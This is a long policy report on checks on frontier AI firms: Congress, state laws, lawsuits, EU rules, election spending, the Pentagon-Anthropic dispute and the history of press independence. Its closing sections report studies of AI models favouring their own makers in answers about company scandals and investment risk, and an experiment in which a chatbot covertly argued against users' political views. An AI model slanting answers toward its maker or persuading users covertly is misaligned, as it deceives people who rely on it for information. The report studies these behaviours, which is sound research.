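As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models. In the United States, the firms that build them are covered by a few state laws, older laws on consumer protection, charities and competition, and a White House agreement that courts cannot enforce. The European Union has binding rules for the most capable models, but its regulators have been able to fine developers only since August.

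### Three bills in Congress

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later, more ambitious proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

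| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release |

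The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest proposal. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect outsiders. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a firm's models improve and require people to keep overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which is close to what the AI firms' employees asked for in July. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the government could impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

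Those emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. The act may also fail to pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two proposals have none.

### The White House agreement

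The Trump administration has preferred agreements with the firms. In September 2026, after a meeting with the president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulatory. On December 3 the administration and the companies set deadlines. The firms must hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and have until January to meet goals on control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord remains nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

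Outside auditors could give the public information that only the firms have now. But an auditor hired by a firm could lose that firm's business by criticizing it. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and lets investors sue over false accounts. An AI firm that dismissed a critical safety auditor would break a promise to the president, who could overlook it.

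The government may have more influence than the agreement suggests. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of what the administration already does. A statute would at least define what a firm must prove to get approval and who can appeal.

### State laws and attempts to override them

California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025. The new law makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects some whistleblowers. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. California can fine a firm up to $1 million for a violation, which is too little to deter a company that spends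 billions of dollars a quarter. These laws mainly help outsiders find out what a firm is doing.

AI firms and their investors have argued that 50 sets of rules would slow them down, and they want Congress to override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again to preempt state laws that autumn, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but they failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal them.

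In June 2026 Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, offered a compromise, the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years and required large developers to plan for risks and report serious incidents. It would also have given a federal AI center $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). States would have kept their powers over consumer protection and product liability, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains.

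The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that several of the draft's requirements closely followed existing state laws. Firms would therefore have faced few new duties, and states could not have added stricter ones while the ban lasted. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

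Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, still aimed for uniform national standards. Trahan's revised version and the other two proposals leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's version. Conservatives who distrust federal control and Democrats who want stricter rules have so far helped the states keep their power to regulate AI. Illinois and its neighbors lost a similar dispute over railroad rates in the *Wabash* case, and the federal commission that followed could not set rates until 1906.

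### Lawsuits under older laws

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe conversations in which the chatbot encouraged delusions or assisted in suicide. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The attorneys general could sue without waiting for an AI law. But the suits concern harm to ChatGPT users, and a state could win without affecting what OpenAI builds next.

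Charity law gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, more control over the company's structure. When OpenAI wanted to free its business from the nonprofit's control, they could have gone to court to stop it, and dozens of California charities and labor groups asked their state to act. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The October 2025 restructuring left a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release and required directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

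This is one of the clearest cases of organized outsiders helping to win a concession that a frontier firm had planned to refuse. They succeeded because OpenAI, unlike Google and Meta, had begun as a charity and needed officials not to object.

### European rules and competition inquiries

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a firm with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of $13 billion, the maximum fine would be $390 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

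In November 2025, after complaints from industry and the American government, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The proposal left the main duties of frontier developers in place.

Competition authorities have investigated the partnerships between AI firms and large technology companies but have mostly not intervened. Between September 2024 and March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic or Microsoft's with OpenAI as mergers. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but found that Microsoft had not gained control. A company can therefore finance a frontier firm, supply its computing power and sell its models without triggering a merger review.

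Authorities have been more willing to act when a dominant company shuts out competitors. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Meta's policy on WhatsApp unfairly kept out other firms' AI assistants, and Italy ordered Meta to suspend the policy while it investigated. As in the AT&T case, the complaint came from would-be competitors that needed access to a network.

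In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the demand in March 2025. That September a judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

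### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI firms and their backers have also tried to influence who writes the laws. They gave mostly to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

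Two networks accounted for much of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. A legislator considering a similar bill could conclude that the industry will spend millions to defeat him, or that an AI firm will spend even more to help him.

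The largest AI-funded spending on a competitive race in the November election was for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, though White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the sum nearer $4.1 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". White also counted 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, and the side with AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of them. On election day, voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

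These defeats are weaker evidence of a public revolt than they seem. Democrats won control of Congress, and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost with or without AI money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Much of the rest went to primaries and safe seats. Donating to a certain winner can't change the result, but it may earn the winner's goodwill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry uses such donations to reward loyalty and inflate its success rate.

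A small result in North Carolina fits Galbraith's theory better. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost. But the alliance was much smaller than Public First, so most of the money for stricter AI rules still came from a network that a frontier firm supports. The best-funded allies of voters who want limits on every AI company may therefore depend on one of those companies.

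OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The firms could easily spend more. Anthropic alone spent over $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the AI super PACs spent on the entire election.

### What governments stand to lose

Governments have their own reasons to want AI firms to prosper. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4 percent of the economy. Furman cautioned that other industries would probably have grown more without the AI boom, since electricity and borrowing would have been cheaper. Still, a president facing an election in a year will notice a sudden drop in investment before any gain in other industries.

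Tax revenue gives California officials a similar reason to prefer rules that do not hurt Anthropic's share price. The state taxes its highest earners at up to 13.3 percent. If Anthropic's employees in California took $50 billion of their nearly $250 billion in stock awards as taxable income in one year, the state would collect about $6.7 billion at that rate. California has regulated AI firms despite this incentive.

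Some people want governments to own part of the AI firms, so that the public shares in the profits. In a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent of large companies' market value, which they would pay in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and at that value the tax would bring in about $44 billion from Anthropic in a year, or roughly $165 for each American adult. OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

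The main objection to a government owning shares in these firms is that it would be regulating its own investment. If it owned 10 percent of a $1.75 trillion company, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 4 percent would cost the public $7 billion. The federal government already has some interest in every firm's success because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, but a tax on all companies does not favor any one of them. A government that owned shares in today's leaders would also lose money when a newcomer took their customers, so it might protect those leaders from competition.

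Offshore oil shows the risk of a government profiting from an industry it regulates. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, an American agency, both collected billions of dollars a year from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the government split the agency because the two tasks conflicted. Norway had separated these roles in 1972, when it created a state oil company and a separate directorate to oversee the industry. A public AI fund could follow that model by holding shares in many companies without voting them, and by keeping its managers separate from the regulator. Some conflict would remain, because the legislature that sets the regulator's budget would still want the dividends.

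### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department used its power as a customer to try to remove limits that Anthropic had placed on Claude. The department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use, and in late February he gave Anthropic a few days to agree.

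Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems. He also threatened to compel the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

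Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label. The Defense Department got six months to phase out Claude, which suggests how much it had come to rely on the system. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

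The department said it had no plans for either use, and that elected officials and the law, not a private company, should decide what the military does. This is a serious argument, especially for anyone worried about AI firms, because a veto over national defense would give one of them more power. Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up with the technology. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

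The government gave Anthropic a label that threatened its sales to other companies, and Hegseth at first claimed that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. This went well beyond letting the contract end and buying from a competitor, as any dissatisfied customer might.

Anthropic sued in March, and within weeks the courts had partly restrained the executive. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked the measures against the company, finding that the government had probably punished it for publicly criticizing the department. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case.

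In this dispute, the state's power served the executive more clearly than the public. Congress had not voted on either of the disputed uses, and the government was trying to remove a limit on its own conduct. An administration that can punish a firm for keeping a safeguard could also punish one for publishing an unwelcome test result. Such power is easier to trust when a legislature has set the rule in advance for every company and a court can review how officials apply it. The Pentagon's demands did not meet these conditions, and an informal system of approving new models would not meet them either.

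The government did not win either. Anthropic kept its limits, and nine months later it sold shares in the largest public offering on record. The department had little leverage because its contract was worth at most $200 million and Anthropic had billions of dollars in other sales.

### When AI firms ask for regulation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked Congress to regulate companies like Anthropic. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the firms and government power to block risky training. A firm that built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

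Sacks's charge has some merit, since costly rules can protect established firms from newcomers. Developers of open-weight models would find it especially hard to satisfy a regulator that wanted a dangerous model withdrawn after release. The leading firms would also save money if a common rule let them all slow down without losing customers to one another.

The charge applies less well to the waiting period. A firm with a four-month lead over open-weight models could lose half to three-quarters of it by waiting 60 to 90 days while its followers kept working. A firm seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to choose that rule unless it expected the rule to bind them too. Legislators can also reduce the advantage that regulation gives large firms by exempting small ones. The duties in the June draft applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

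A firm can also ask for regulation that would not bind it for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a network that wants light regulation. Officials can learn more from a firm's spending and the clauses it opposes than from its general support for rules.

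AI firms' requests for regulation can make a law easier to pass, but they are not countervailing power, since they come from the companies that need checking. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed these requests and wanted to make independent monitors compulsory for all the companies. Some railroads supported the Interstate Commerce Act, which regulated them, and it still helped many farmers. The firms' support matters less than who writes the details of a law and whether the regulator can find enough experts who do not hope to work for the firms.

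### Whether the law can arrive in time

Legislatures have moved faster on AI than they did on railroads or oil. California passed its AI law less than three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Illinois farmers waited 11 years for their railroad law. The EU took longer than California. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine frontier developers more than five years later.

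The technology is also moving much faster. At the rate Roodman measured, the cost of a given level of AI performance would fall about 45-fold during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it in roughly six months. A rule that assumes people direct the research could be out of date before it takes effect.

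Drago and Laine fear that people will lose their leverage before governments act. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that there is time to reform institutions. They expect AI to transform society and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but say that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They consider making society more resilient the most neglected defense.

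The disagreement matters because differences in speed compound. Over the three years a law might take to work, workers would keep only an eighth of their leverage if it halved every year, but about four-fifths if it halved every ten years. Nobody knows the rate, but Kapoor and colleagues have the better case where leverage comes from jobs across the whole economy, because most employers change slowly and people keep their votes in the meantime.

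Their argument is less reassuring about power inside the AI firms. A firm can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganize. If Cotra is right that a lead of a few months could become decisive, the public might have little warning, because everyday life would change little until the firm used its advantage. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence.

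The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would give the government a law it could use at short notice, as Roosevelt used the Sherman Act. But until the act's other measures took effect, an official deciding whether to stop a model might have to rely on what its developer chose to disclose.

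## Who controls the information people use to judge AI firms

Every check on an AI firm depends on outsiders finding out what it does. Customers can't leave a firm, and voters can't punish it, over a practice they have never heard of, and courts rarely learn of such a practice. Journalists have often supplied this information, but more and more people now get their news through chatbots made by the same firms the public needs to judge.

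### Ida Tarbell and Standard Oil

Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil appeared in *McClure's Magazine* between November 1902 and October 1904. She had grown up in Pennsylvania's oil region, where her father was one of the independent oilmen who fought Rockefeller's 1872 deal with the railroads. Lawsuits and official inquiries had since produced thousands of pages of testimony about the company, but few people had read them together. Tarbell read them that way and showed how secret railroad rates had helped build the monopoly.

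Standard Oil tried to influence what the press wrote about it. Henry Rogers, one of its directors, met the journalist Ida Tarbell regularly for about two years to give the company's side. He stopped after she published evidence that railroad clerks were passing the company details of its competitors' shipments. A few years earlier, Ohio's attorney general had found that an advertising agency working for Standard Oil paid newspapers to print its material as if it were ordinary news.

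In May 1906 the federal Bureau of Corporations reported that Standard Oil was still getting secret railroad rates, and in November the government filed the suit that eventually broke the company up. Ida Tarbell's articles in *McClure's* were only part of the cause, since oil producers had been complaining for more than thirty years and Roosevelt had already sued other trusts. But the articles gave a regional complaint a national audience. *McClure's* could pay for years of research because advertisers wanted to reach its several hundred thousand readers.

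### How newspapers became independent of parties

Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) found in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* that the share of daily newspapers in large American cities that described themselves as independent of a political party rose from 11 percent in 1870 to 62 percent in 1920. Excluding papers that called themselves, for example, "independent-Republican", the 1920 share was 40 percent.

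Because a label proves little, the researchers also compared how newspapers covered two corruption scandals 50 years apart. In September 1872 the *New York Sun* published evidence that a congressman had used shares in a railroad construction company, Crédit Mobilier, to reward other politicians, almost all of them Republicans. Of eight newspapers in the sample that supported the Republican president, four did not mention the evidence that month, and the other four reported it about two weeks late, in articles full of words such as "lie" and "slander".

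The Teapot Dome scandal began in 1922 with news that a Republican government had leased naval oil reserves to a private company. Insults had almost disappeared from news articles by then, but three Republican papers printed nothing about the leases for more than two weeks. Most city residents could read about the leases in an independent paper.

Gentzkow and colleagues explain the change mainly by the growing profit from selling news. In their model, a newspaper weighs the profit from extra readers against the reward for protecting a politician. Suppose a scandal would attract 2,000 extra readers, each bringing in half a cent from advertising after printing costs. Publishing it would earn $10, so a favor worth $50 is enough to stop the newspaper from running it. If the city grows and paper becomes cheaper, the same scandal might attract 40,000 extra readers, each bringing in one cent after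 printing costs. Publishing would then earn $400, and the $50 favor would no longer be enough.

The real price of newsprint fell by about four-fifths between 1870 and 1910, and by 1890 faster presses had cut the equipment cost of printing a page to a fifteenth of its 1870 level. Americans bought one daily paper for every 20 people in 1870 and one for every four in 1920. Independent papers gained more readers in cities that grew faster, and population growth accounts for about a third of the increase in their share of circulation.

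All these changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate. Petrova (2011), in *Newspapers and Parties*, gives better evidence on advertising. She found that places with higher advertising revenue were more likely to have independent newspapers. The result held when she used only differences in advertising rates that came from rules on outdoor advertising and newspaper distribution, so the link is unlikely to exist just because independent papers attracted more advertisers.

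The independent press was a check on power that arose largely on its own, though not in the way Galbraith described. No law made newspapers break with political parties, and readers did not have to organize. They bought papers for their own use, and the exposure of corruption was a by-product. Olson identified this kind of by-product as one way around the free-rider problem. The government helped with cheap postage, but this mattered more to a national magazine like *McClure's* than to a paper sold on city streets.

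A press that depends on advertising can lose its independence, or close, when advertisers leave. American newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertisers in 2005 and less than $10 billion in 2022. Most of that decline came before ChatGPT existed, and much of the money went to Google and Facebook. Losing newspapers also weakens other checks, such as voting. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2009), in *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, used newspaper openings and closings since 1869 to estimate that one additional paper raised voter turnout by about 0.3 percentage points.

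### What it costs to buy silence

Newspapers that no longer need a party's money may still accept a bribe. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, Besley and Prat (2006) modeled what a government would have to pay to keep a scandal quiet. Suppose that n outlets know about it, and that those which publish share an audience worth a in total. If all of them publish, each earns only a/n. But if the others accept bribes, an outlet that refuses has the story to itself and earns all of a. The government therefore has to offer every outlet a, and it will do so only if:

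n × τ × a ≤ r

Here r is what silence is worth to the government, and τ is what it costs the government to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit. Strict laws against bribery raise τ.

Suppose the audience for a scandal is worth $10 million to the outlets that publish it, silence is worth $100 million to the government, and τ = 1. With two outlets, each would earn $5 million if both published. But the government must pay each of them $10 million to stay silent, because an outlet that published alone would get the whole audience. Silencing both costs $20 million, so the government pays. With 20 outlets, each would earn only $500,000 if they all published, but each still costs $10 million to silence. The total is $200 million, twice what silence is worth to the government, so it doesn't pay and the public learns of the scandal. If τ rose to 6, silencing even two outlets would cost too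 much, at $120 million.

The same reasoning applies to a firm if r stands for what the firm would lose from exposure. A scandal that cut 1 percent from the value of an AI company worth $1.75 trillion would cost its shareholders $17.5 billion, enough to pay 1,750 outlets $10 million each. A firm that rich could afford to pay off many outlets, so their number alone gives little protection. But it can't pay them safely, because one honest editor could expose the whole scheme, and the attempt would become a bigger story than the one the firm wanted to hide.

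The number of outlets that matter may also be small. In Besley and Prat's model, when outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, only a few spend enough to uncover the hardest stories, and the government bribes those few. Thousands of websites repeat news about AI, but few newsrooms can tell whether a firm's claim about its own AI model is true.

Firms and governments can also influence the press without bribes. A firm can give friendly reporters early access, as Standard Oil gave Tarbell access to Rogers. A government can favor an owner's other businesses, which is why Besley and Prat expect outlets with independent owners to be harder to influence. Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*, founded Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

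### The price list from Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s under President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and the press, kept receipts and filmed the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records from 1998 to 2000 to compare how much he paid each group.

| Group | Approximate total per month | Whom he needed |
|---|---|---|
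| Television channels | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |
| Politicians | Less than $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Judges | $250,000 (an estimate from incomplete records) | A majority of the Supreme Court, and judges in sensitive cases |

Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority in 2000. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to switch parties and five more to inform on their own parties. He had 69 to choose from, so no single politician could demand much. A television channel could demand more, because any popular channel he didn't pay might broadcast what the others were hiding. He paid the most-watched channel $1.5 million a month.

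The owners' wealth may explain part of the difference, since a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. But their channels were heavily in debt, which should have made the owners cheaper to bribe. The government could also use force instead of bribery. After one channel reported on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government revoked its owner's citizenship and gave control to friendlier shareholders, but this led to protests in Lima and condemnation abroad.

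Montesinos departed from the model by ignoring small outlets. He didn't interfere with *El Comercio*, a respected newspaper that printed about 80,000 copies, or its cable channel, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000, Channel N repeatedly showed a tape of him bribing a congressman. The larger channels then showed it too, and Fujimori's government collapsed. This supports the model's basic claim that a single outlet can be enough to expose a government.

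McMillan and Zoido give another reason for television's high price. People are more willing to protest if they expect others to join them, and a broadcast lets viewers know that others have seen the same thing. But a million people could each learn about an AI firm's misconduct in a private conversation with a chatbot without knowing that anyone else had. So even an honest chatbot may be less useful than a television channel for starting a campaign.

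### Chatbots between readers and sources

If people learn about the world mainly from one AI assistant, the firm that owns it controls their main source of information, including information about the firm itself. The firm can shape the assistant's answers without having to bribe anyone.

Chatbots and AI summaries can also take readers away from the news sites whose reporting they use. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of searches that did not. The two kinds of search may have differed in other ways, and Google said in August 2025 that its total clicks to websites were fairly stable. Still, publishers whose articles answer simple questions have good reason to worry about losing readers.

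Licensing payments from AI firms replace some of the lost income. In *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, Sine (2026) says that some of these agreements also help a publisher's work appear prominently in a chatbot's answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and would lose business if people stopped visiting websites. If he is right, though, an AI firm can offer a publisher readers as well as money, and could later withdraw both.

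The largest publishers do not yet depend on licensing payments from AI firms. Amazon's reported payments to *The New York Times* are about 1 percent of the newspaper's revenue. Smaller publishers could become dependent much sooner. If a newspaper takes in $10 million a year, including $500,000 from licensing its work to an AI firm, and makes a profit of $300,000, it would lose money without the license. Its editor might therefore hesitate to run a damaging story about that firm.

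There is little evidence so far that such payments have suppressed critical coverage. In May 2024 the news site Vox published the documents on OpenAI's agreements with departing staff. Its parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI later that month, and Vox kept publishing critical articles about the firm, with a note disclosing the deal. But self-censorship is hard to observe, because nobody outside a newsroom sees the stories it decides not to pursue.

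AI agents could give their makers more control than chatbots do, because an agent also acts on what it finds. In November 2026, the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warned that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville (2026), who co-wrote it, sets out the argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. All the major AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026, and they want people to use a single assistant to shop, book holidays, read the news and deal with the government. Whoever controls that assistant could charge sellers for access to customers, favor advertisers and choose which political news a person sees.

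Colville accepts that these risks are smaller when people can easily switch to another agent. He expects switching to become harder because the largest companies connect their agents to products that people already use. Google's assistant draws on 29 Google products, including Gmail, Maps and Android. A new company could build an equally good agent and still have no access to a customer's email or calendar.

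France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already control more than 84 percent of the agent sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, describes what such firms could do with that market share. Neither the figure nor the institute's account is evidence that a firm has used an agent to hide news about itself.

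One proposed remedy is to make AI agents answer to the people who use them. The Open Markets Institute's earlier report, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, asks policymakers to require this, or at least to make sure users know when an agent is working for a company. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) proposes public access to computing power and independent models, so that people can run agents that no large platform controls. It also calls for common technical standards and rules to stop platforms from shutting such agents out. The state would have to create or enable most of these protections.

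### How well chatbots persuade

In British experiments described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people discussed a political issue with a model instructed to argue for one side. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 percentage points (41 percent) more than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

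Researchers in such experiments choose the topic and pay people to discuss it, which a chatbot's maker can't do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had registered voters in three states use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of those voters to three groups for another eight weeks.

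For one group, the chatbot subtly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them about ten times as much, by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points.

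The hidden persuasion failed mainly because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The group held more than 92,000 conversations in all, but even after these changes, 40 percent of its members never had one that mentioned basic income.

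The experiment is good evidence that an AI firm would struggle to secretly change users' opinions on a subject they rarely mention. It is less reassuring about opinions of the firm itself, because someone who asks a chatbot whether its maker is trustworthy, or whether a bill to regulate AI makes sense, has already raised the subject. The firm could also influence that person without arguing openly, by leaving out an unwelcome fact, and the person would have no reason to notice.

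### Whether models favor their makers

Some models discuss their own makers more favorably than they discuss other AI companies. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models to discuss them, using 25 prompts. They scored how favorably each answer treated the company in the story, then checked whether a company's models treated their own maker more favorably than the others. They published their plan before running the experiment, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.

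Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their makers, but the researchers found no evidence that models from Google, Meta or Alibaba did. On their scale, 0 means that a company's models treat it no differently from its rivals, and 1 means that they always defend it and always condemn the rest. xAI scored 0.15. The top of the scale is a poor comparison for that score, because a model anywhere near 1 would be too obviously biased for anyone to trust.

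In one of the most favorable answers, Claude Opus 4.7 discussed a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and advised the user to keep the subscription. The advice may well be sensible, and nobody could tell whether it was biased without seeing how Claude treats similar complaints about other companies. Covering every combination of model, story and prompt in the experiment would take 108,150 answers, far more than any user could compare.

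*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a different test, in which models estimated the chance that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The prompts varied which company the user was considering investing in. Three Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic. Two OpenAI models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Google's Gemini gave an estimate about 1.2 percent higher when the company was Google. Anthropic's models favored their maker in both experiments, while OpenAI's models did so in only one, so the bias seems to depend partly on the question.

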